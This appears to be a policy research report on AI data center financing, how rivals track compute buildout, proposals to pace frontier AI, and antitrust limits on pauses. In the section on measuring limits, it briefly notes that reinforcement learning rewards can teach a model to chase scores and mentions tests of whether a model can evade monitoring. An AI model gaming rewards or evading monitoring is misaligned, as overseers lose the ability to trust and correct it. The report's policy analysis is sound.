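Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* cites a source who put the delay at one year, although Oracle said the project was on schedule. The permit has since been delayed further. The developers changed the fuel cell design in October, and in early November they and the state asked to cancel a December hearing. The next governor, who plans to pause large data center projects on her first day in office, will probably make the decision. KRWG's *State,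 developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the finished buildings have no power.

Oracle is still committed to paying the rent, but the lease couldn't guarantee a pipeline, and the date moved. The lease may have encouraged the builder to build before it had a permit. Construction was well under way in June, three months after the first pipeline refusal, and a builder has little reason to wait for a permit when its tenant can't leave. A builder without such a lease might also have kept going if it expected to win approval eventually.

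The rent terms also weaken the pressure to open on time. A binding contract makes lateness expensive mainly when full payments start on the planned date, and Oracle's notice postpones those payments. According to Reuters' analysis, force majeure clauses are becoming more common in data center agreements, so future commitments to build may bind developers more firmly to a sum of money than to a schedule.

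A permit delay at one developer's site is close to the kind of event that could show whether rivals react to each other, but this one also affected rivals' access to money. A person close to SB Energy, which is developing an Ohio campus for OpenAI, told Reuters that the news was affecting its financing talks. Any rival that now slows down could be responding to its lenders rather than to OpenAI's setback.

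### Microsoft's unused option

In October 2025, Nscale announced that it would supply Microsoft with about 104,000 Nvidia chips at a 240 MW site in Ward County, Texas (Nscale, 2025). Microsoft also held an option on a second phase of 700 MW, starting in late 2027. On November 5, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had turned down the option. Nscale disputed some details and said the option covered about 500 MW on its own land.

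Kalia's *Microsoft will not expand Texas data center deal with UK's Nscale* cites a source who said Microsoft made the decision several months earlier, before Nscale filed for its IPO in September. The main reason was the long wait for approval of the site's power connection, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*. In October Microsoft also pulled out of a deal for Nscale's first British data center, where the grid connection wasn't due until the 2030s.

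The option allowed Microsoft to wait to see whether the power would arrive and then decline the second phase, while its contract for the first 240 MW continued. Nscale now has to find other customers for the second phase or give up billions of dollars in future revenue. It was already in talks with several, so the phase could still open on time with a different tenant.

Oracle and Microsoft each faced a site that couldn't get power on schedule. Oracle was bound by its commitment to Jupiter, in New Mexico, and stayed. Microsoft was free to leave its site in Texas and did. The contracts didn't bring power any sooner, but they determined who would bear the cost of the delay. In New Mexico that is Oracle and, to a lesser extent, Blue Owl, and in Texas it is Nscale. But the two sites differ in many other ways. Jupiter already had finished buildings, while Microsoft was deciding about a phase that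 wasn't due to start until late 2027.

### Whether better developers sign earlier

Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks data center projects, says that developers who locked in power and equipment early deliver faster. This is plausible, since a site with a transformer on order can open before one without. But developers who sign early may also have more money, better sites or more experienced staff, and might have finished first anyway.

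Early signers could finish sites much faster than late signers even if signing early had no effect. Suppose half of all developers are capable and finish a site in two years, while the other half take four. If 80% of the capable developers sign early but only 20% of the others do, early signers take an average of 2.4 years and late signers 3.6.

The collateral rule in Ohio's tariff favors companies with strong credit and plenty of cash, so if the signed projects open on time, their wealth could explain that just as well as the contract could. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing two sites that belong to the same developer, one with equipment reserved early and one without. They could also compare data centers just above the tariff's 25 MW threshold, which have to sign the contract, with those just below it, which don't. But developers can shrink a request to stay under the threshold,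 and frontier sites are many times larger than 25 MW.

Because equipment is scarce, buying early may mainly move a developer ahead of others in the line. Even a careful comparison would then correctly show that signing early helps each developer that does it, although the industry as a whole gains nothing.

| Case | Type of commitment to build | What happened to the date | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
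| AEP Ohio's tariff | Minimum payments for up to 12 years, added in July 2025 | Developers sign earlier; no visible effect on openings yet | Inflated queue, end of the freeze, projects moving to other states |
| Texas, Batch Zero | Deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, added in July 2026 | ERCOT paused the study and new connections in August | The governor's audit, ERCOT's entry rules |
| Anthropic's shortage | Too little capacity ordered in 2025 | Capacity came later than Anthropic needed it; some existing sites changed users | Faster growth than expected |
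| Project Jupiter | Lease that Oracle can't end | Construction continued, but the opening may slip by a year or more | Pipeline refusals, late permit, changes to the power plant |
| Nscale's Texas site | Option that bound only Nscale | The second phase lost its expected tenant; its opening date is uncertain | Slow approval of the power connection, possible changes in Microsoft's needs |

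## What developers can learn about one another's plans

Developers rarely publish full construction plans, so their competitors piece them together from public records, satellite images, company accounts, suppliers and leaks. Microsoft had decided against expanding at Nscale's Texas site several months before the press found out. A rival that planned around the expansion during those months would have been reacting to capacity Microsoft no longer wanted. In the models of races with a shared danger, a lag like this can determine whether developers keep a promise to hold back. Such lags also matter for commitments to build, because a rival can't respond to a contract it doesn't know about.

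### Grid requests and permits

A request for a grid connection is often the earliest and least reliable sign of a new site. Data centers made up at least 357 GW (87%) of the 410 GW in the Texas queue in spring 2026. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), classes 311 GW of that as phantom demand, which leaves about 46 GW. A rival that counted every data center request would therefore overestimate the Texas buildout almost eightfold.

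Permits come later but contain much more information. A data center normally needs an air permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. The application lists the generators, and operators often install enough to power the whole site at peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, according to Epoch AI.

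In Texas, builders also file expected completion dates with the state. The date for the ninth of ten buildings at OpenAI's Shackelford County site is April 18, 2028, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment. In July 2026, rivals could see that the building would likely open around October 2028, 27 months later. However, schedules change, and some local governments don't put permits online.

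Permit records can also reveal a delay before the developer admits it. In New Mexico, federal regulators opened a full review of Project Jupiter's gas pipeline on May 15, and SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. On June 10, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. It sent its force majeure notice in September, about four months after the pipeline records made that schedule implausible. Such records are hard to track because they are scattered across agencies. SemiAnalysis uses software agents to watch thousands of government websites, some of which publish scans of handwritten documents.

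### From cooling equipment to chips

Satellite images reveal a site later than permits do, but they are stronger evidence that the project is real, because few companies install chillers for a project they don't intend to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its method.

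Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center from an announcement, a news story or an existing database. Sometimes it finds one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus turned up Amazon and Microsoft buildings nearby. If researchers know only the county, they look for freshly cleared land and familiar building shapes. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

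The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into the amount of heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

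144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW.

Most checks are not that close. When Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch AI also tuned the model on some of them, so errors at new sites could be larger. Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors. At Fairwater Wisconsin, researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

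The next step is to get from power to chips. For each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power, from sources such as chillers and company reports. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. The computing equipment accounts for 103 MW of that, a figure that the builder, Crusoe, also reported. If each Nvidia chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the computing equipment, a building holds

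103,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) = about 49,000 chips.

Crusoe's own figure is 50,000 chips per building. Each chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so a building has about 127,000 H100 equivalents and the eight buildings together have just over a million. At most sites, Epoch AI also has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

Opening dates are harder to judge than size because the last months of work happen indoors. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four Abilene buildings were running, with 0.6 GW of total power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is consistent with only two buildings running. Epoch AI now thinks the other two opened in late May. In September, Oracle told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW per building. The November 1 opening date for the last two buildings is an estimate based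 on how long an earlier building took. Epoch AI's latest listed image of the site is from July.

### How much of the world's compute is visible

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* relied on public reports and covered only 10–20% of capacity. Coverage has improved quickly since Epoch AI began using images and permits to track sites.

| Date | Share of world AI compute covered | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 15% | 13 |
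| March 2026 | 26% | Not given |
| September 2026 | 44% | 86 |
| December 3, 2026 | 46% | 96 in a recent count |

The shares come from Epoch AI's launch announcement, its *Largest AI Data Center*, its September update and its current methodology. The 96 sites have a total of 15.1 GW of IT power.

The December figure has a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much compute exists. Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip sales, and those sales figures are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Sites below 100 MW are the easiest to miss. Epoch AI believes it has found most of the sites that have held the record for largest, so a rival can track who is building the largest site much better than who has the most total capacity.

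### What outsiders can see in China

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia and lists no permits among its evidence. Researchers judged whether a building was running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored smears that moving fan blades can leave in satellite images. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May, the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted the building as operational. The completion date for another building came from a local government notice.

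Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings now running have 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. In early November that was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, so the share is now closer to 5%. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes the cross-checks on the estimate for the three buildings. Cooling for four buildings (one not yet open) comes to 286 MW, the substation can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators can supply 230 MW.

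The power estimate is therefore fairly reliable, but the chip count is less so. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's sales that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. It also assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the wider area. If every rack were in use, the site would have nearly a third more computing capacity than estimated.

Outsiders may have only leaks to tell them about plans at other Chinese sites. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to serve users, with no current plan to train models on them. Tom's Hardware relays another, from a single unnamed source, that the developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center and switched on part of it. Leaks can reveal what chips are for, which satellite images can't show. But DeepSeek's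 schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, so the date in a leak may turn out wrong even if the leak describes the plan accurately.

### Company accounts and supplier statements

Securities filings and earnings calls are more trustworthy than announcements because executives who mislead investors in them face legal risks. However, they mostly describe the company as a whole, and they come out weeks after the quarter ends. Anthropic's IPO filing is unusual in setting out contracts supplier by supplier.

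Companies can also be vague about bad news in their filings. Core Scientific, which builds sites for the cloud company CoreWeave, had promised to deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025. In its second-quarter filing, it blamed weather and construction for unspecified delays. A satellite image from October 29 showed several buildings in Denton, Texas, without chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss its target.

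Even when analysts combine all these sources, they know only roughly how much compute each developer uses. Epoch AI published estimates for December 2025 nine months later, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
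| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

SpaceX's range is the narrowest, probably because it ran most of its computing at a few large sites of its own. Google's and Meta's ranges are wide because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total power over time, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Even so, a rival could not have told from these figures whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute.

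Builders sometimes reveal what a developer does not disclose. Crusoe published Abilene's power and chip numbers in its 2024 impact report. But such statements are partly advertising. In September 2025 an executive at DataOne, which was building a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, said that a 50 MW building was about to be ready, but in mid-December the chillers for half of it were still not in place.

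### Did half of 2026's capacity slip?

In February 2026, Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due that year would be late. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline found up to 11 GW worldwide with no sign of construction and 5 GW under construction. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, estimated the late share at about 40%. Some news outlets then reported the delays as cancellations.

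Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that SemiAnalysis had hardly changed its forecast for the end of 2026. Over six months, the forecast had changed by about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that they and others lease.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be right because they divide by different totals. Sightline counts late projects as a share of what companies had announced for the year. SemiAnalysis measures changes in its own forecast, which had already pushed speculative projects back to 2028 or later. Suppose companies announce 12 GW, an analyst expects 7 GW, and 6.8 GW opens. Then 43% of the announced capacity is late, but the analyst is off by less than 3%. Delays within the year, such as a site opening in November instead of July, also don't change a year-end forecast.

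Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree about how much data center capacity is under construction. A Bloomberg article based on Sightline's data reported that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the US in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis counts more than 5 GW at the two largest hyperscalers alone, which suggests that Sightline missed many sites. But some of those buildings may not have been due until 2027 or later, in which case they don't belong in the comparison.

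SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, and the article also advertises them. A forecast that barely changes can still be wrong. Its predictions about particular sites are better evidence of accuracy, although SemiAnalysis chose which ones to mention.

The year isn't over, so the outcome is only partly known. Of the five large sites that Epoch AI had expected to reach about 1 GW of total power by July, New Carlisle was two months late, Colossus 2 and Abilene were each four months late, and Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus still haven't reached that level. None was canceled, and Abilene opened its last six buildings within the year. These sites fit SemiAnalysis's account, in which real projects continue, but delays of several months were normal even among them.

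Even half of the 16 GW that Sightline expected in 2026 would have been a record. Nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025. A rival should discount announcements heavily, but allow for a few months of delay at sites that have money and equipment.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Many developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a site. Researchers at James Madison University found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia communities with existing or planned data centers, according to Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*. In Tucson, the public learned that Amazon was behind a development called Project Blue only because someone sent a journalist the wrong document. The agreements can last for years, and they keep the developer's name secret when a rival would gain most from knowing it.

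OpenAI pledged on November 5, 2026, to avoid these agreements when it negotiates data center deals, two days after voters across the US backed candidates who favor curbs on data centers. Bass (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* that the company also wants its wider set of promises written into law. The pledge covers only agreements with public officials, and proprietary information stays secret, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. OpenAI's contracts with landlords and chipmakers can remain confidential. Partners such as Oracle also own much of its infrastructure, and the reports don't mention a similar promise from them.

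OpenAI's promise to disclose its plans is separate from any commitment to build or to hold back, and OpenAI would lose little except goodwill by breaking it. A law requiring disclosure would bind its rivals too, so OpenAI would no longer reveal its plans without seeing theirs.

OpenAI has also promised to report each year on energy use at its site in Pike County, Ohio, which may give rivals a more useful check. Large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a busy site with 1 GW of total power capacity uses 5.3–7.0 terawatt-hours a year. A far lower figure would suggest that much of the site was idle, although rivals might learn this up to a year late.

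### Suppliers that serve several rivals

Some companies can see competing developers' plans through their business with them, without satellite images. Crusoe built the Abilene site for OpenAI, is working with Microsoft on the land next door, and is developing the Goodnight site that Google is expected to use. Microsoft rents compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX rents it to Anthropic and Google while training its own models. Makers of chips, memory and turbines know how much each customer has ordered and when it wants delivery, and learn of a cancellation long before the public does.

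Suppliers have good reason to keep each customer's orders secret from the others, and their contracts probably require it. Customers can still learn something from the terms they are offered. If the quoted wait for a transformer grows from two years to three, other buyers have probably placed large orders. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that when a buyer drops out, the slot goes to the next buyer in line. A developer that is suddenly offered an earlier delivery date can guess that someone has cut back, but not who.

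Suppliers' voluntary statements are less reliable. A turbine maker that warns every customer about heavy demand encourages all of them to order sooner, even if no rival has changed its plans, so a sales pitch could start the same race as a real order.

A cloud company can see what a customer orders, how many of the customer's machines are in use, and perhaps whether they are working together on one large job. When the cloud company also competes with the customer, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic, most of the information passes from the customer to its competitor.

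Developers may also know more than the public because they buy research. SemiAnalysis says all of the world's largest technology companies use its data center model. If so, several rivals are probably planning from the same estimates and would share any mistakes in them.

### What stays hidden

Developers can find a data center without learning who uses it. DayOne's site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, is one of the world's largest, with 473 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's June list gives neither a chip owner nor a user for it. Even when a site's owner is obvious, the user may be a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

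It is even harder to find out what a developer uses its compute for. According to reported figures, OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 compute to research and training and half to serving users. But that is an average for the whole company, published long after the work was done. Rivals also cannot tell from images or permits whether a developer has trained a model it has not released.

Cancellation terms are mostly secret as well, so construction in progress proves that someone is spending money, but not that the tenant couldn't leave.

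### Which commitments a rival could check

| Promise | Aim | Can a rival check it with today's sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a large US site by a given date | Build | Yes, usually within a few months |
| Pay a supplier a minimum sum | Build | Only if one of the parties discloses the terms |
| Start no new large sites | Hold back | Mostly yes in the US, less reliably elsewhere |
| Leave a finished site idle | Hold back | Often, from fans, vapor or energy reports |
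| Keep one site below a power limit | Hold back | Only if the breach is large |
| Keep total compute below a limit | Hold back | No |
| Train no model before a given date | Hold back | No |

A promise not to start large sites is the most practical of the commitments to hold back. Free satellite images can show land clearing soon after it begins, and the sites in the construction record then took 4 to 30 months to run their first chips. A developer could still cheat by renting existing capacity, spreading its chips over many small buildings or building in a country with few public records.

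Limits on size are harder to enforce, because about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. If a site has a limit of 1 GW and the estimate is 1.2 GW, the developer may well have stayed within it. If the estimate is 1.4 GW, there is still roughly a one-in-ten chance that it did, assuming errors in both directions are equally likely. For total compute, a limit of 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 would have fallen inside the estimated ranges for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so outsiders could not have told whether either had exceeded it.

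Take-or-pay minimums bind developers most firmly to build, but they are also among the hardest commitments to check because they leave nothing physical to observe. A developer that wants a rival to believe in such a contract has to publish it, including the exit terms. Publishing a promise not to train would achieve much less, since a rival would still need access to the developer's computing records to know whether it was keeping the promise.

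## Joint limits, shared capacity and competition law

Frontier developers compete to build, but they also rent sites to one another, and since the summer of 2026 some of their leaders have proposed slowing down together. A rental contract commits the tenant to pay for capacity, so it counts as a commitment to build, while a joint slowdown would be a commitment to hold back. US competition law treats the two very differently. Renting out a site adds computing capacity to the market, but an agreement among rivals to produce less is among the most serious violations of that law.

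### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, could be worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but from early 2027 either company can end it on 90 days' notice. Three months' rent at the current $1.25 billion a month is $3.75 billion, or about 3% of that maximum. Even if Anthropic stayed until the end of 2029, it would pay only about $54 billion at the current rate, so the maximum probably assumes that it rents much more capacity.

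A developer can rent a rival's spare site instead of building its own, but only if it trusts the lease to last. If SpaceX wanted its chips back, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that takes at least a year to build, so a careful tenant would keep ordering capacity elsewhere. Anthropic signed with Nscale in August, and its partners announced the $63 billion Broadcom deal in October. But Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that it might have wanted those contracts even with a secure lease.

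The rent also helps SpaceX build. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, owning and running the 340 MW at Colossus 1 costs about

0.34 × $8.5 billion = $2.9 billion a year.

The rent is $15 billion a year. If it covers only Colossus 1, SpaceX keeps about $12 billion of that, which would pay for roughly 0.3 GW of new capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt, or nearly another Colossus 1 every year. The margin is smaller if the rent also covers part of Colossus 2. Even so, the lease looks more likely to have sped up the race than to have prevented duplicate building, because it let a competitor use chips that SpaceX could spare and brought in money for SpaceX while it is still expanding.

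A longer lease might avoid more construction. If Anthropic could count on Colossus 1 until 2029, it could skip building a site of the same size, worth about $13 billion, though it would depend even more on a rival.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests a narrower kind of sharing, in which labs pool compute for safety testing so that no lab skips tests because it needs its chips for other work. This would hardly affect how much capacity any lab builds.

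### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement about AI systems that do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The statement set no limit, and an employee's signature doesn't bind the employer.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, tried to turn the request into a policy. Under its proposal, the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. IFP also recommends making data centers easier to build and opposes broad bans. Its version of pacing would conflict less with take-or-pay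 contracts than a general halt would, because the chips would stay in use.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the companies themselves to slow down. On September 29, he, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement and doesn't limit how fast anyone trains or builds.

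Amodei announced more specific steps on November 30. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work. But Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

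On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in *People must remain in control of the future* for evolving, industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman say they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models in September without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. They don't specify a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty.

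### Measuring the limit

Altman and Brockman want to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each piece of text, a tester records the probability p that the model gave to what actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives a 50% chance to one word and 12.5% to the next, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better for both measures.

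OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), his idea is that each lab would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in response but argued that loss makes a poor limit by itself because it measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can then make the model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

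| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants external auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

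OpenAI didn't propose perplexity as the only measure, and perplexity may now be more useful than the older models suggest. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has advanced quickly since GPT-5.3. Verification is a harder problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI calculated its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Pachocki also accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between labs.

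| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Pace of automated AI research | Nobody yet; it asks for tools to be developed | Nobody |
| IFP's design | Research above a risk threshold | Government, with new verification technology | Nobody, unless the government adopts it |
| White House accord, September | No set limit | Company teams and an outside auditor | Six companies, voluntarily |
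| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Use of new models in capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Capability, measured by perplexity and other tests | Not stated | Nobody |
| Kaplan, December | Capability and use of new models in research | Outside auditors, among others | Nobody |

### What a limit on compute would catch

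All these proposals concern what models can do or how developers use them, and none caps chips, gigawatts or new sites. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) came closer to a limit on compute. It suggested that leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability. It also proposed an international authority, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute. Inspectors could have restricted how a developer used its system, but the plan would not have stopped anyone from building more compute.

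A cap on the compute for each training run is the most obvious alternative to a limit on loss, but a cap at Grok 4's level would not have restricted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. According to Kaplan's figures, those models each took fewer than 100 trillion trillion operations to train, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 needed, and many took far fewer. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, made a similar point to thezvi's readers in defense of perplexity, saying that a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

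Limits on construction would be even less precise. Suppose an H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, could then complete 100 trillion trillion operations in

10^26 ÷ (276,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = about 906,000 seconds,

or ten and a half days. A ban on new large sites would still leave every major developer with enough chips to train a model of that size. It would mostly restrict the number of experiments a developer could run and the number of customers it could serve. Since most of Anthropic's compute bill goes to research, training and internal use, fewer chips could still slow progress noticeably, just not at a threshold anyone could choose in advance.

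Limits on capability target the danger more directly, but rivals can more easily see when someone breaks a limit on construction. A workable agreement might need both, with outside auditors to check the models and satellite images to show whether anyone is preparing to abandon the agreement.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains an older and more drastic commitment to hold back. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The clause was still in the charter in March 2026, when Felstead analyzed it.

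If OpenAI kept this promise, it could end the race between two developers, which is more than any of the 2026 proposals would do. But the promise has no enforceable trigger. The charter doesn't define which projects count as safety-conscious or how to determine the odds. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, so one could already argue that the two-year condition is close to being met. OpenAI would still decide whether its rival qualified and was actually ahead.

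Altman and Brockman's November proposal also describes a different future, in which many companies keep competing under shared standards. The charter's promise to stop competing would be hard to combine with long contracts. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would still owe its suppliers, and the obvious way to cover those payments would be to let the rival use the capacity. The promise would then leave the buildout almost unchanged.

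Felstead adds that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but a rival would have to accept its help, and the resulting agreement between the two would raise a legal problem.

### Why competition law distrusts a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But price-fixing and agreements to restrict output are illegal per se, whatever the reasons behind them. A court could see a coordinated pause as an output restriction, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

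The earlier two-firm example shows why courts are suspicious of agreements to limit capacity. Without an agreement, each firm builds 30 units, the price is 70 and each earns 900. If they agree to build only 22.5 units each, the price rises to 85 and each earns about 1,012. A cartel would choose the same cap. The firms might have chosen it because they feared a disaster, but customers would still pay 21% more.

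Amazon, Google and Microsoft would find a cap on data centers especially hard to defend because they sell computing as well as use it, so agreeing to build less would directly reduce the supply of cloud services. A limit on training alone would let them keep serving customers, so today's prices might not rise, but it would still delay new products. Neither kind of limit has a clear precedent.

Safety may not be an accepted defense. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be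 more sympathetic to a monitored pause over catastrophic AI risks, since most of the potential victims aren't parties to any transaction, but no lawyer could promise that.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and developers of similar models pause too. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. The risk is highest if they all sign a contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells them all when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

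The models of races with a shared danger suggest that restraint works best when rivals can see it and rely on it. Notification, verification and penalties make that possible, but they would also help to prove in court that an agreement existed. Talks held to prepare an agreement could create legal risk too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of training investment, release dates and the pace of innovation as much riskier legally than warnings about security flaws. Exchanging construction schedules would probably also be risky.

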